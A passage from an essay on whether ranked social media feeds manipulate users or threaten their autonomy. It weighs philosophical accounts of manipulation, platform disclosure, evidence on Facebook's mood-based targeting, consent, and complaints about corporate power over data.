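But ignorance isn't always the problem. In the digital addiction experiment, people predicted their own use fairly well and still used their phones more than they wanted to. The woman could learn every weight in the formula and still be awake at twenty to eleven, much as a smoker can know exactly what nicotine does and keep smoking. A time limit that she couldn't cancel on the spot would probably help her more than an explanation. Information seems more likely to help when a feed affects people's opinions. A man who knew that X's ranked feed contained less than half as many posts by news organisations as the chronological one could look for news elsewhere.

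Stanford HAI's *Your For You algorithm disagrees with you* describes a study which found that what X showed its users did not match the values they said they held. A monthly summary of this mismatch in their own feeds would bear on users' autonomy more directly than a table of weights, because they could then ask whether they want to be the people their feeds are serving.

One objection to disclosure is that hardly anyone reads it. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network, and 98% missed a clause in its terms of service requiring them to give up their first-born child. Article 27 puts the explanation of the feed in the platform's terms too. Still, a disclosure can help people who never read it if journalists and researchers explain it to them accurately. X's January 2026 release contained no weights, yet a later post telling people that the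 algorithm rewards those who "raise the vibrations of X" got more than 350,000 views.

People might also use what they learn to cheat. Messing thought that some of the labels in the 2023 code, such as one for cryptocurrency spam, might give scammers hints about avoiding detection. This risk is a good reason to keep some thresholds secret, as X still does, but a weaker reason to keep everything secret, because some rules work even when everyone knows them. Antipov reports that X counts a complaint in its ranking only if the post appeared in the complainer's home feed. A group that agrees in a private chat to report someone's post therefore gains little by knowing the rule.

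Privacy is a more serious obstacle. The most revealing data about a feed is the record of what millions of people watched and when. Sharing such records with researchers is risky. Cambridge Analytica got its data on Facebook users from an academic. Synthetic data avoids the risk but can't reveal a bias that the model learned from real people. Vetting researchers and letting them work only in secure conditions, as Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act provides, looks like a better compromise, although it makes research slower and leaves out most journalists.

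Finally, disclosure can make a system look accountable without changing it. CSMaP's *Twitter's transparency theater* made this criticism in 2023, and Thickstun said the January 2026 release offered "a pretense" of transparency because nobody could really use it for oversight. heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* suggested that X was trying to pre-empt European regulators, who had fined it the month before. The criticism applies less to the August release, in which X published the weights that its critics had complained were missing. But only X can change those weights, and it can do so, or stop publishing them, whenever it likes.

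## Is it manipulation if nobody intends it?

Even full disclosure of a platform's code might show only that engineers designed a system to increase engagement, and that it identified some users' weaknesses without being programmed to. Whether that would be manipulation depends on how manipulation is defined, which philosophers dispute.

An invented case helps to compare their answers. A man has just moved to a city where he knows nobody. Late in the evening he tends to watch videos in which someone cooks dinner and chats to the camera as if to a friend. The ranking model has learned that people with histories like his watch these videos to the end, especially after ten at night, so it fills his late feed with them. It has no category for loneliness. He often watches until one, and he has turned down two invitations from colleagues because he was tired. No employee of the company has heard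 of him or thought about lonely users.

### Reason, trickery, pressure and character

One old idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. The clearest example would be a subliminal message that made people buy Coke without thinking, if such messages worked as well as many people believe. The man's videos don't work like that, since he sees them, enjoys them and could say why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that guilt trips and nagging don't shut down a person's thinking either, so a strict version of this definition leaves out much of what people ordinarily call manipulation. A looser version, which covers every influence other than reasons, is too broad because it would count dressing up for a job interview as manipulation.

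Manipulators can also appeal to reason. *Online manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022) discusses Moti Gorin's example of a politician who gives voters good arguments for protecting the environment. She does not care about the environment and uses the arguments only because they win votes.

In 1996 Robert Noggle proposed that manipulation is the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the manipulator's own ideals for them. These include the ideals that beliefs should be true, that attention should go to what matters for the choice at hand, and that emotions should suit the situation. Shakespeare's Iago manipulates Othello in this sense, because he makes him believe that Desdemona is unfaithful while knowing that she is not. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) considers Noggle's account the most significant of its kind.

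Much of it fits the lonely man. He pays too much attention to the videos and too little to his colleagues, and he feels he has company when he doesn't. But nobody tried to cause this, and the ranking model has no ideals for him to fall short of.

Nagging and peer pressure are also hard to fit under Noggle's definition, because they needn't trick anyone. In 2025 he broadened it, defining manipulation as influence that works by getting people to make a mistake, such as acting against their own better judgement. Nagging can wear someone down until she does what she still thinks she shouldn't. The woman scrolling at twenty to eleven would be making the same mistake if she thought she ought to stop.

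Other philosophers treat some manipulation as pressure too weak to be coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who lets a patient know that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. The patient isn't convinced, but feels intimidated and takes the drug. The lonely man faces no such pressure when he leaves his feed. Companion chatbots that make users feel guilty for saying goodbye fit this account much better.

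Marcia Baron, who looks at character more than at single acts, describes manipulativeness as the vice of steering other people too much, in the wrong ways or towards the wrong ends. The opposite vice is steering them too little, as when a host lets a drunk guest drive home. A company that runs thousands of experiments to find out what keeps people watching could plausibly be guilty of steering them too much. But Baron thinks a manipulator must intend to influence someone, perhaps unconsciously. In an example that Jongepier and Klenk quote, Baron points out that it would be strange to apologise for unknowingly manipulating someone. The same apology sounds less strange from a company that has just discovered what its software was doing to lonely people, so ordinary usage may not settle whether manipulation by machines requires intent.

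### Hidden influence

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) developed one of the most influential accounts of manipulation, with online platforms in mind. They argue that manipulating someone means influencing their decisions intentionally and covertly, by targeting and exploiting their weaknesses as decision-makers. An influence is covert if the person isn't conscious of it and couldn't easily become so by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. The weaknesses include biases that most people share, such as following the crowd, and personal vulnerabilities, such as a particular fear or a shortage of money.

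For Susser and colleagues, manipulation is hidden, whereas persuasion and coercion are open. A mugger, who coerces, wants the victim to notice the knife. Deception is one kind of manipulation, such as falsely telling a partner that their mother is coming to visit so that they will clean the house. Other kinds play on desires or emotions without changing beliefs. Some nudges are manipulative and others aren't. Susser and colleagues don't count nutrition labels as manipulative, because the labels help people think. They think putting healthy food at eye level plausibly counts, because it relies on a bias that customers don't notice, though its benefits might still justify it.

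Susser and colleagues give two reasons why digital platforms are well suited to manipulation. First, platforms collect enough data to detect people's weaknesses, including temporary ones. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about detecting when young users felt "defeated", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements at teenagers, but Susser and colleagues note that it didn't deny that it could. Second, platforms can act on what they detect because, unlike billboards, they can change what each user sees from moment to moment.

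In *‘Hypernudge’* (2016), the legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced a term for this kind of influence, which combines nudging with the large-scale collection and analysis of data. A cafeteria manager who puts fruit at eye level arranges one shelf for everybody and may leave it that way for months. A hypernudge is more like a shelf that rearranges itself for each customer, records what she reaches for, and rearranges itself again before she has chosen. A single nudge is hard to identify in a feed because the feed is a series of arrangements, each depending on how the user reacted to the last.

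These are good reasons to think that platforms could exploit people's weaknesses, but weaker evidence that they succeed. In the experiments, tailoring political messages to people's characteristics gave a modest advantage at most. In the invented case, success is assumed. The man's loneliness makes him easier to keep watching, the feed exploits it, and he can't easily find this out, so only the intention is missing.

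### Does it help to know?

Most users know in a general way that platforms design feeds to hold their attention. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, gives the example of Marianne, a moderate Republican who believes that Twitter favours posts that stir up emotions and knows that the radicals she follows are trying to make her angry. After browsing, she still resents the media and the left more than before. Klenk thinks she has been manipulated, which would mean that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden and that knowing about it doesn't always protect users.

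Defenders of the hidden-influence account can reasonably reply that Marianne knows the general principle but can't tell which posts reached her because of it, or which of her habits gave them their high scores. The lonely man might likewise know all about engagement and not know that his loneliness has anything to do with the cookery, and he wouldn't learn this from the explanations that apps now offer.

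Another of Klenk's characters, Zaire, knows more because she works in online marketing. She has no plans for children, but as her thirtieth birthday approaches she sees more and more advertisements for baby products, and she understands exactly why. She tries to ignore them but starts to doubt her decision. The influence can be even more open in cases outside technology. Anne Barnhill describes a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York and keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. The tactic is obvious, but she feels guilty and cancels the trip. In one of Gorin's examples, a man is competing for a promotion with a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic. He drinks in front of her, keeps offering her drinks, and openly wants her to relapse.

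Susser and colleagues suspect that open temptation is usually a failed attempt at the hidden kind. They say that people who know someone is trying to influence them can take that into account when they decide. That may be true of a salesman's flattery, but it is much less convincing for the recovering alcoholic, whose knowledge gives her little protection. It also seems doubtful for the many phone users who can foresee their own overuse.

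Jongepier and Klenk suggest a possible solution: someone can know about an influence in the abstract but stop thinking about it while absorbed in a feed. The influence would then be hidden while it affects them. But on this reading, "hidden" comes close to meaning "not on their mind at the time", which is true of most influences on most people.

Klenk also objects that the account makes manipulation depend on the victim. If a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride and she sees through it, then on this account he hasn't manipulated her, although he did what he would have done to anyone else. Susser and colleagues can reply that he tried to manipulate her and failed, and that he is still to blame for trying. Klenk's practical worry is harder to answer. If manipulation stops once users notice it, teaching users to notice it looks like a cure, and governments may find that easier than making companies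 change their products.

People who deny that manipulation must be hidden can still agree that hiddenness makes it worse. Jongepier and Klenk call opacity and personalisation "aggravating factors", which tend to make manipulation more effective or harder to avoid but are not essential to it.

### Whose intention?

Noggle, Baron, and Susser and colleagues all hold that manipulation requires some kind of intention. In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, Graff (2025) considers who could have that intention when a feed influences someone, and finds no satisfactory candidate.

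Philosophers disagree about whether a company can intend anything, and most who believe that companies have intentions explain them in terms of the intentions of individual people. One could instead attribute to a company whatever intention best explains its decisions and statements. But companies control their statements carefully, and what they do say is often too vague to reveal their intentions. Thomas Nys and Bart Engelen saw a manipulative intention in Google's suggestion that app developers should "consider multiple monetization models" to maximise revenue. Graff replies that this suggestion doesn't specify how anyone is supposed to influence users.

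Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, said in 2017 that its creators had known they were exploiting "a vulnerability in human psychology" to take up as much of people's time as possible. That is strong evidence of intent at the start. But Parker had stepped down before Facebook launched its News Feed in 2006. Klenk (2024) also says in *Rethinking Manipulation* that the connection between such an intention and the actual influence on any one person is tenuous.

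The intention is no easier to find in individual employees. A company can cause harm that none of its staff could reasonably have foreseen, because each worked on only part of the product. This defence gets weaker once someone investigates. If a researcher at the company reports that the videos are keeping lonely people up at night and managers leave the ranking alone, the managers can no longer say they didn't know. They could still say they didn't want it to happen, since tolerating a side effect isn't the same as aiming at it.

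Graff also considers whether the algorithm itself could have intentions, but argues that the question is so controversial that people who want to restrain platforms shouldn't rest their case on it. A planner that had learned to change its users would come closer to having an intention than a model that predicts only the next click, but whether it had one would still be disputed.

Manipulation can't be defined simply as any influence that makes people decide badly, as Graff shows with the example of a message from a friend. In a version adapted to the lonely man, a friend from his old city calls at eleven one night and invites him to share a holiday cottage in August. He says yes because he is miserable, although he can't afford it and would have refused at lunchtime. The call distorted his judgement at least as much as any video, but the friend knew nothing about his mood and didn't manipulate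 him. An account of manipulation that doesn't require intention therefore needs another way to distinguish the friend from the feed.

### Influence that ignores reasons

Klenk proposes that manipulators are careless about reasons. They want someone to do, think or feel something, and they choose a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons to do so. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, compares this with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit. Unlike a liar, who sets out to communicate something false, a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. The politician with the environmental arguments counts as a manipulator because she would have dropped them for a catchy song if the song had won more votes. The father's guilt trip also counts, however open it is.

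In the 2021 version of this account, a manipulator needed an aim. By 2024, Klenk put more weight on functions, which a system can have regardless of what anyone at the company intended. Klenk also replaced "careless" with "indifferent", because many manipulators plan carefully. A recommender system has the function of keeping people engaged. In Klenk's example, YouTube's "watch next" system may offer an extremist video, but not because the video reveals any reason to watch it.

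By this standard the lonely man's feed is manipulative, because its formula would put the cookery videos first whether or not he had good reason to watch them. His friend's call is not manipulative, assuming the friend gave the dates and the price because he wanted the man to judge whether the trip suited him. If the friend had been ready to say anything to fill the spare room, the call would have been manipulative, even though he knew nothing about the man's mood. The call's lucky timing doesn't affect Klenk's verdict.

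Klenk suggests applying the account to features such as notifications by asking why designers chose them. "Your friend has replied" gives someone a reason to open an app. But if the company sends it only to bring people back, and would be equally willing to send an empty message that worked as well, the notification is manipulative. This makes the account hard for outsiders to apply, because two companies could send the same notification and only one of them would be manipulating users.

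Klenk's account also leaves unclear what a ranking would have to do to not count as manipulation. A company that ranked posts by whether users called them worth their time would be paying some attention to reasons, though only through a rough proxy. Klenk accepts that the account needs a fuller explanation of what it takes to reveal reasons to someone.

Klenk also distinguishes acting manipulatively from being manipulated. In Klenk's view, a person's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way, as when Iago's lies lead Othello to kill Desdemona. Technology could then manipulate people without having any intentions. But to apply this to the lonely man, we would have to say what injustice his feed has done him, which is much of what critics and defenders of feeds disagree about.

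### Influence that exists because it works

Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson propose a different replacement for intention in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), edited by Jongepier and Klenk. They suggest that an act by a person, institution or machine is manipulation only if its tendency to influence people in that way partly explains why it happens.

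They introduce the condition with the example of Jane, who has been superstitious about cracks in the pavement since childhood. She mistakes a thin streak of mud for a crack, becomes anxious and avoids it. The mud has given her a false belief and a pointless fear, but it hasn't manipulated her, because its effect on people like Jane has nothing to do with why it looks like a crack. Likewise, a stranger in a shop doesn't manipulate a man by resembling his former partner, even though the resemblance makes the man want to drink again.

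The friend who offered the cottage is in the same position as that stranger. He would have called at eleven and said the same things even if the man had been cheerful. But the man gets cookery videos late at night because similar videos have kept people like him watching. Pepp and colleagues can say this without claiming that anyone intends it. They think the condition also covers unwitting manipulation by people. Kate Manne describes a woman who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. She doesn't consciously want to make them feel guilty, but the tendency of such presents to do so helps explain why she gives them.

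The condition doesn't make every successful recommendation manipulative. A carpenter's feed may show him videos about dovetail joints because they keep carpenters watching, and few people would object. Pepp and colleagues therefore suggest combining the condition with an account of what makes the influence itself manipulative, such as Barnhill's, which resembles Noggle's but adds that the person falls short of the ideals in ways that typically aren't in their interest. The lonely man's case is then more like the carpenter's if the videos help him through a bad month, but it looks much more like manipulation if they keep him from making friends.

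### Neural networks, jingles and sad films

Graff thinks Pepp and colleagues are moving in the right direction, but doubts that anyone can reliably apply their condition to a deep neural network. Often nobody can tell whether the lonely man is getting cookery videos because he is lonely or because he recently looked at woks.

This is a serious problem for claims about one person's feed on one evening, but less so for claims about a pattern. A company could ask a sample of users how lonely they feel, then check whether the system shows more of these videos to lonely people than to others equally interested in cooking. It could also retrain the model without the late-night viewing records and see whether the difference disappears. The results could show that the system exploits loneliness even if nobody could explain any single recommendation. But outsiders could rarely run these tests, and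 Graff argues that a company shouldn't escape criticism just because nobody can explain its software.

Accounts that don't require intention also risk counting too much as manipulation. A soft drinks company repeats a jingle because it sticks in people's heads, and may not care whether the jingle gives them any reason to buy the drink. By Klenk's definition that is manipulation, and so are many ordinary sales. Pepp and colleagues would say that advertising as an institution manipulates people if it does make them choose worse, while Baron prefers to say that particular advertisers manipulate them.

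Klenk accepts the breadth of the definition because manipulation needn't be wrong. Parents, for example, often influence small children without revealing reasons, because the children couldn't yet follow them. This reply is consistent, but if the word covers an advertising jingle, a parent guiding a small child and Iago deceiving Othello, then calling a feed manipulative is a much weaker criticism than most critics intend. In 2024 Klenk still considered it a "key challenge" to avoid classifying too many generative AI systems as manipulative.

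Films raise the same difficulty. A composer adds violins because they make audiences cry, so their effect on people explains why they are there. The composer could reply that the music helps the audience see why a character's loss matters, which is a reason to feel sad. Barnhill's account would probably exclude the film as well, since sadness suits the story and seldom harms anyone. The audience also bought tickets to feel something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions playing on emotions in drama, along with trickery in games, as manipulation that may not be wrong at all.

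A platform can offer much the same defence when people open its app to be entertained. The defence covers only part of the lonely man's evening, though, because the app doesn't end after two hours as a film does, and he never agreed to stay up until one in the morning.

### What depends on the word

Calling a feed manipulative doesn't settle whether it is wrong. Many philosophers would let an interrogator manipulate a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, even if they think there is always a moral reason against manipulation. A feed can also be wrong without being manipulative. Barnhill therefore suggests asking which feature of an influence led people to call it manipulative, and whether that feature is a problem.

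Shlomo Cohen goes further, arguing that no strict definition can cover every case. Cohen lists features that make an influence more or less manipulative, including an intention to operate someone like a mechanism, the exploitation of weaknesses, a lack of transparency and unwanted effects. The lonely man's feed has most of these features to some degree but lacks the intention. It would fall somewhere between clear manipulation and clear non-manipulation, with no sharp boundary between the two.

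The definition of manipulation matters to people deciding what to do about feeds. If manipulation has to be hidden, a platform might be able to stop manipulating people by explaining clearly enough how it chooses what to show them. If the fault is indifference to reasons, the platform has to change how it chooses. Investigators would also look for emails or testimony about what managers wanted if they had to prove an intention, but they would apply the condition that Pepp and colleagues propose by looking at what the company trained the system to do and how users responded.

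Pepp and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a law that applied only to intentional manipulators would require courts to make fallible judgements about people's states of mind. They also think the concept is most useful when it applies to systematic influences, because regulators can do something about those, whereas they couldn't usefully regulate every streak of mud that might frighten a passer-by.

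Cass Sunstein, who proposes a legal right against manipulation, thinks an approximate definition is good enough for that purpose if it identifies the forms that governments should regulate. Such a definition might well cover a company that knew its feed was keeping lonely people up at night and left it running. The word "manipulation" fits less easily if nobody at the company had checked. Graff compares that failure to negligence and leaves open whether it should also be called manipulation.

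## Does this influence erode autonomy, or is the wrong something else?

A housing company that negligently lets a building decay until it collapses on the tenants has wronged them, whatever it intended. Graff applies the same standard to feeds. On this "autonomy risk view", an influence is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and whoever exerts it could refrain. A company is at fault if it knew or should have known of the risk and did nothing to prevent it.

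Critics then don't have to prove that a feed damaged any particular person's autonomy. Someone who exposes workers to asbestos wrongs them even if they never develop cancer, and even if nobody can tell whether a given cancer came from the asbestos. Similarly, a company could be wronging the lonely man from the previous section even if nobody finds out why he got cookery videos on a particular night.

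The qualifier "other things equal" matters because a risk can be worth taking. A platform also has to put something first, so "refraining" presumably means choosing a less risky ranking. Nearly everything enjoyable carries some risk of this kind. A gripping novel, for example, predictably keeps some readers up too late. Graff addresses this by looking for influence that will probably leave people substantially less autonomous than they would otherwise be. The novelist's influence doesn't meet that standard, but the standard also requires critics to prove more.

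### Alice and the concert

Graff's main example is Alice, who uses an invented platform called Sharely. Alice had meant to use her free evenings to learn French. One evening she sees photo after photo of her friends at parties and clubs, and becomes dissatisfied that she has spent all her recent free evenings at home. Then an advertisement for a ticket seller appears. She clicks on it, finds a band she vaguely likes, asks her friend Brandon to come and buys two tickets. Sharely's neural network had learned that people like Alice tend to click on such advertisements after seeing such photos, especially in the evening.

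A concert with a friend sounds like a good evening, and Graff agrees that influencing one evening hardly matters, but worries that the influence keeps happening. To explain what Alice would then lose, Graff sets out two conditions for an autonomous life.

The first condition is that she can act for normative reasons often enough. She fails it if she acts on impulse, for no reason, or if what moves her isn't really a reason. For example, a man with a toothache is mistaken about his reasons for seeing a dentist if she bribed her way through dental school and can't treat it. This condition also rules out a case that Frankfurt's theory doesn't. A wife raised to put her husband's wishes before her own may endorse every desire she has, but many people would hesitate to call her autonomous.

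The second condition is that her decisions fit her commitments and plans. Good reasons often support several options, and Alice has some reason both to see the band and to study. Her decision to learn French settles the choice by making studying more important to her. She can change her mind and have many different projects. But if she gives up French, she should do so knowingly, instead of noticing a year later that she has stopped. Someone with no plans for her evenings can't lose anything in this way.

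Each of the two conditions can fail in two ways, which makes four cases. The influence can weaken a person's abilities, or it can create circumstances in which even a capable person will probably choose badly.

| | Responding to reasons | Keeping to one's own plans |
|---|---|---|
| **Weakened abilities** | Heavy use makes it harder to concentrate or to tell true from false | Constant comparison lowers her self-esteem, so she gives in to what others approve of |
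| **Bad conditions** | A false story looks true | A tempting offer arrives while she is in a passing mood |

Giving users reasons may fix one failure but not another. Suppose Sharely shows Alice a message that her activity suggests she would like livelier evenings. If she agrees on reflection, she is now responding to a reason. But if Sharely shows her reasons to go out every time she feels insecure, she may still never learn French.

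### Passing moods

Graff distinguishes between inducing a mood and exploiting one. Sharely's photos induced Alice's insecurity. If she had come home insecure after a bad day, and the system had detected this and shown her the advertisement then, it would have exploited a mood it didn't cause.

Neither is always wrong. In an example from Noggle, someone describes starving children vividly so that the listener will feel sad enough to give the children's suffering its proper weight. Graff changes the example so that the listener has little money to give and, after long thought, has chosen a conservation charity. If the speaker knows this and gives the description anyway, it interferes with a considered commitment.

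Sharely doesn't know about Alice's French, but Graff thinks a company can still foresee the problem, for two reasons. A considerate friend would be selective about playing on her moods, whereas training rewards the system for using any mood that leads to clicks. The system also has records of her scrolling and cursor movements, which may let it detect her moods more precisely than most people could.

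The best-known evidence that a platform can detect moods is the leaked Facebook document from 2017 on young users' feelings. IBTimes UK's *Facebook targeting 'insecure' children and young people, leaked secret document reveals* reported that it concerned users as young as 14 and described spotting "moments when young people need a confidence boost". The Next Web's *Facebook accused of targeting vulnerable teens with predatory ads* (2017) reported that two of Facebook's Australian executives had written it.

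In *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017), Facebook called the story in *The Australian* misleading and said the company "does not offer tools to target people based on their emotional state". It said the research was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves and used anonymous, aggregated data. It also admitted that the research had not gone through the company's review process.

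In a letter to Meta eight years later, the US senator Charles Grassley (2025) wrote that this denial appeared misleading. He quoted messages in which Joel Kaplan, then the company's head of global public policy, asked whether the company was really unable to confirm that it didn't target people by insecurity or feelings. Its deputy chief privacy officer replied, "that's correct, unfortunately". In *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2025), Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at the company, told the Senate that emotional targeting was widespread and that the company sold advertisers access to teenagers in a fragile state. According to Grassley's letter, she also alleged that girls who deleted a selfie were then targeted with ads for beauty and weight-loss products.

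These are one former employee's allegations, and the messages show only that the company couldn't rule the practice out. Facebook's statement about its tools and the privacy officer's reply could both be true. A system that learns who clicks on what, and when, might send diet advertisements to insecure girls, and the company would find out only if it checked. This could happen even if no advertiser could ask for it and no engineer had created a category for insecurity.

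### Has anyone measured the risk?

Graff calls the argument's examples mostly illustrative and leaves a fuller review of the evidence to later work. That evidence matters to the asbestos comparison. Researchers found more disease among workers exposed to asbestos than among unexposed ones, so nobody has to trace each cancer. Graff accepts that the comparison fails unless people are generally better placed to exercise autonomy without the influence of such feeds.

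The evidence for this is uneven. Feeds contain falsehoods, but ranking doesn't always add to them. In the 2020 experiment on Facebook, untrustworthy sources made up a larger share of the chronological feed than of the ranked one. On weakened abilities, Graff cites a 2023 review that links excessive use to attention problems and poorer memory. But people who struggle to concentrate may also scroll more, so the link alone doesn't show which causes which. Findings on self-esteem are inconclusive, possibly because the effects vary so much between people.

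The evidence is strongest for the fourth case, in which something tempts people away from their plans, because many participants in the digital addiction experiment chose to limit their own app use. But their choice doesn't show that a ranking system picked the moments when they were least able to resist.

*Commercial Online Choice Architecture* (Nys and Engelen, 2022) raises a deeper objection. People often act non-rationally anyway. They choose whom to marry partly on a hunch, and they yawn because someone else did. Critics who fault every non-rational decision therefore set a standard that hardly anyone meets. It is also misleading to assume that someone would have decided more rationally if a platform had left her alone. Without Sharely, Alice might have bought the same tickets because a colleague was humming one of the band's songs.

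Bonicalzi and colleagues also warn that it would be naïve to imagine a self closed to outside influence, since decades of psychological research suggest that people's surroundings affect even the choices that seem most their own. They add that the same research shows how easily a malevolent system could take advantage of people.

Graff replies that autonomy comes in degrees, and that the argument requires only that a feed reduce it substantially more than ordinary life does. This is a fair answer, but it makes the argument depend even more on a comparison few researchers have attempted. A difference is at least plausible. The colleague who hums a tune today may talk about evening classes tomorrow, so chance influences pull Alice in various directions and partly cancel out, whereas a system that has learned what she clicks on when she feels insecure will pull her the same way every time.

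Nys and Engelen also argue that people's commitments leave a lot of room for influence. A shop can steer a vegetarian towards its own brand of lentil burger without violating her autonomy, because she never cared which brand she ate. They are skeptical of viewers who binge on a Netflix series and then say they didn't really want to, since the binge may reveal what those viewers care about. Likewise, Alice may care more about her friends than about French, despite what she told herself in January. But Nys and Engelen accept that recommendations may take someone far outside her original commitments through many small steps.

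On one view, the main wrong is the company's attitude, not a loss of autonomy. A company whose app gets people running as often as they had hoped is still at fault if it cares about its users' aims only as long as this pays. This seems too strict. Bakers may care about their customers' breakfasts only because they want to sell bread, and few people think this wrongs anyone. Indifference looks much worse when a company can foresee that its product will hurt some of the people who use it, as with a gambling site that tempts people who are trying to stop.

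### Does consent settle it?

Nobody has to use a feed, and many people value theirs highly. Nys and Engelen explain that this resembles Adam Smith's defence of markets, in which each side gives the other what it wants and either can walk away. The user gets free videos, and the company gets attention it can sell.

*Autonomy and the social dilemma of online manipulative behavior* (Botes, 2022) lists three things that can spoil a person's choice: too little information, a reduced capacity to decide because someone has targeted her at a vulnerable time, and undue influence that exploits the vulnerability. Alice accepted Sharely's terms, perhaps when she wasn't vulnerable. Her acceptance plausibly covers ranked posts and advertisements in general, much as buying a ticket to a horror film covers frights that the audience can't foresee in detail. It less plausibly covers an advertisement timed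 for when she feels worst about herself, since she had no idea she was agreeing to anything like that.

Botes also thinks that respecting people's autonomy means respecting their choices over time, not only at a single point of contact. Someone who sets a half-hour daily limit has made it fairly clear that her earlier agreement doesn't extend to a second hour.

In 2022 the philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar raised a different doubt, about whether users have a reasonable alternative. A company may be able to train a good prediction model on data from only a fifth of its users. Once that many people share their data freely, the model can infer much the same things about everyone else from the few details they can't avoid revealing, such as which browser they use. Users who guard their data therefore get worse services and almost no protection. Their only other option is to stay offline,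 which isn't practical for most people.

This argument is strong for the internet as a whole but weaker for a single video app, which most adults could delete at any time. Consent seems a good answer to critics when the user is an adult who is happy with the time she spends on the app, but it is a poor one for a 14-year-old or someone who keeps trying to stop using it.

### What recommendations can add to autonomy

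Feeds may reduce autonomy, but they can also increase it. Recommendations can show people new options as well as spare them irrelevant ones, and Raz considered an adequate range of options a condition of autonomy. A boy in a small village may learn from a feed that some people repair church organs for a living.

Brown argues that recommendations can help people understand themselves. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a playlist described as "sapphic". Brown also imagines Hao, a man in his forties who has been with his wife since his early twenties. He has long known that he is bisexual, but this plays little part in his life. When he notices how many of his recommended posts are for LGBTQ+ people, he begins to wonder whether it should play a larger part.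 Friends can also prompt such questions, but they know only what he has let them see.

The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to letting generalisations about other people settle what is in one's own mind. It would be odd to announce that you are angry on the basis of a wristband's analysis of your voice. Brown replies that House and Hao didn't defer to the software in this way, because the recommendations prompted them to ask a question that they then answered themselves.

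Opacity can spoil this. Brown's third character, Farah, grew up in a conservative Muslim family and now considers herself a progressive Muslim. Her feed fills with posts for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she still behaves like one, and limits contact with her conservative relatives. But the system may have picked those posts mainly because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with a large Muslim population. If so, she has distanced herself from her family to overcome a trait she doesn't have.

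The difference seems to be how each person used the recommendation. House could test the idea against her own feelings, so it hardly mattered why Netflix had suggested those series. Farah treated her feed as evidence of how she behaves, and the true explanation for it would have changed her mind. Brown therefore wants platforms to explain what they mean by "similar users" when they recommend something because such users liked it. Farah would need to know whether those users behave as she does or merely live nearby. For the most complex models, engineers often can't yet give a clear answer.

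Giving users more control could have a drawback. If House had told Spotify exactly what to play, she would probably never have seen the playlist. Brown suggests that a platform could mention the pattern and ask, for instance, whether someone who often engages with LGBTQ+ posts would like more of them. That might work well for House, but the same question could expose a teenager whose parents check her phone. Companies might use software that can detect something a person has told nobody to help her understand herself, or they might use it to target her with ads for products such as diet pills.

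### A complaint about power

Benn and Lazar think critics who focus on what these systems do to each user are making the weaker case. They accept that some of this influence is manipulation, but they judge how serious manipulation is by how likely it is to succeed and how much worse off it leaves the person. They think targeted advertising usually rates low on both, and they find it hard to get very upset about people spending slightly too much money or screen time.

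They may underestimate the harm of the lost time. The digital addiction experiment attributed 48 minutes of use a day to problems of self-control, or about 290 hours a year. Ranking may account for only part of this, but losing that much time is more than a minor nuisance.

Benn and Lazar's own complaint is that companies exploit users as a group. One person's data are worth almost nothing, so a user who gets free videos in exchange can't easily claim that the company has exploited her. They imagine millions of people who each own a piece of a priceless jigsaw puzzle, with many duplicates of every piece. A collector buys a full set without telling the sellers what the pieces would be worth together, then spends a great deal on assembling the puzzle. No single seller has lost much, but as a group they have given up something valuable, and they would have asked for more if they had been able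 to bargain together.

Users who give up their data give up knowledge and power as well as money. During the Covid pandemic, Apple and Google held information about people's movements and contacts that could have helped governments understand how the virus spread. Benn and Lazar object that the companies' executives, not elected officials, decided how to weigh privacy against public health.

Benn and Lazar also describe "stochastic manipulation", which has little chance of changing any one person's behaviour but can change what a large group does. If a million voters see a message and each has a 0.5% chance of switching from one candidate to the other, about 5,000 will switch, and the gap between the candidates will change by about 10,000 votes. Hardly any of these voters has a serious complaint, but everyone has reason to worry that a few people can do this. Benn and Lazar add that even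 the suspicion of such manipulation is harmful, because people who think that software controls their opponents stop listening to them.

The evidence for such effects is mixed. The experiment that removed political advertisements found none, although it could easily have missed a change in one voter in 200. Switching on X's ranked feed did shift opinions, and those shifts would matter a great deal across a whole electorate. The complaint about who controls the data doesn't depend on either result.

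Either diagnosis can apply without the other. If a hundred small companies, none with political influence, ran feeds that kept people up against their better judgement, Graff would object, but the complaint about power would mostly disappear. If one company ran every feed in the country and its users were entirely happy with how they spent their time, the complaint about power would remain, but Graff would have little to object to. Both objections could apply to today's largest platforms.

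### What each diagnosis would change

If the wrong is a risk to autonomy, companies should make their products safer. Graff doesn't propose specific rules, but a company that accepted the argument would presumably test whether its feed draws people away from their plans, restore some stopping points and stop its system from timing advertisements to users' moods. It couldn't excuse itself by showing that nobody meant harm.

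Benn and Lazar want societies to decide collectively how companies may use people's data and who benefits from it. A safer feed from the same company wouldn't resolve their main complaint. Clearer consent forms wouldn't either, because each user would still be negotiating alone.

Fixing one problem can make another worse. To avoid interrupting Alice's French, Sharely would have to know about it, which means collecting even more information about her. Benn and Lazar notice the same difficulty with privacy. A few trusted platforms could manage everyone's preferences and keep other companies away from their data, but this would make those platforms even more powerful. Benn and Lazar don't want to hand this power to governments instead, and they admit they have no appealing solution.

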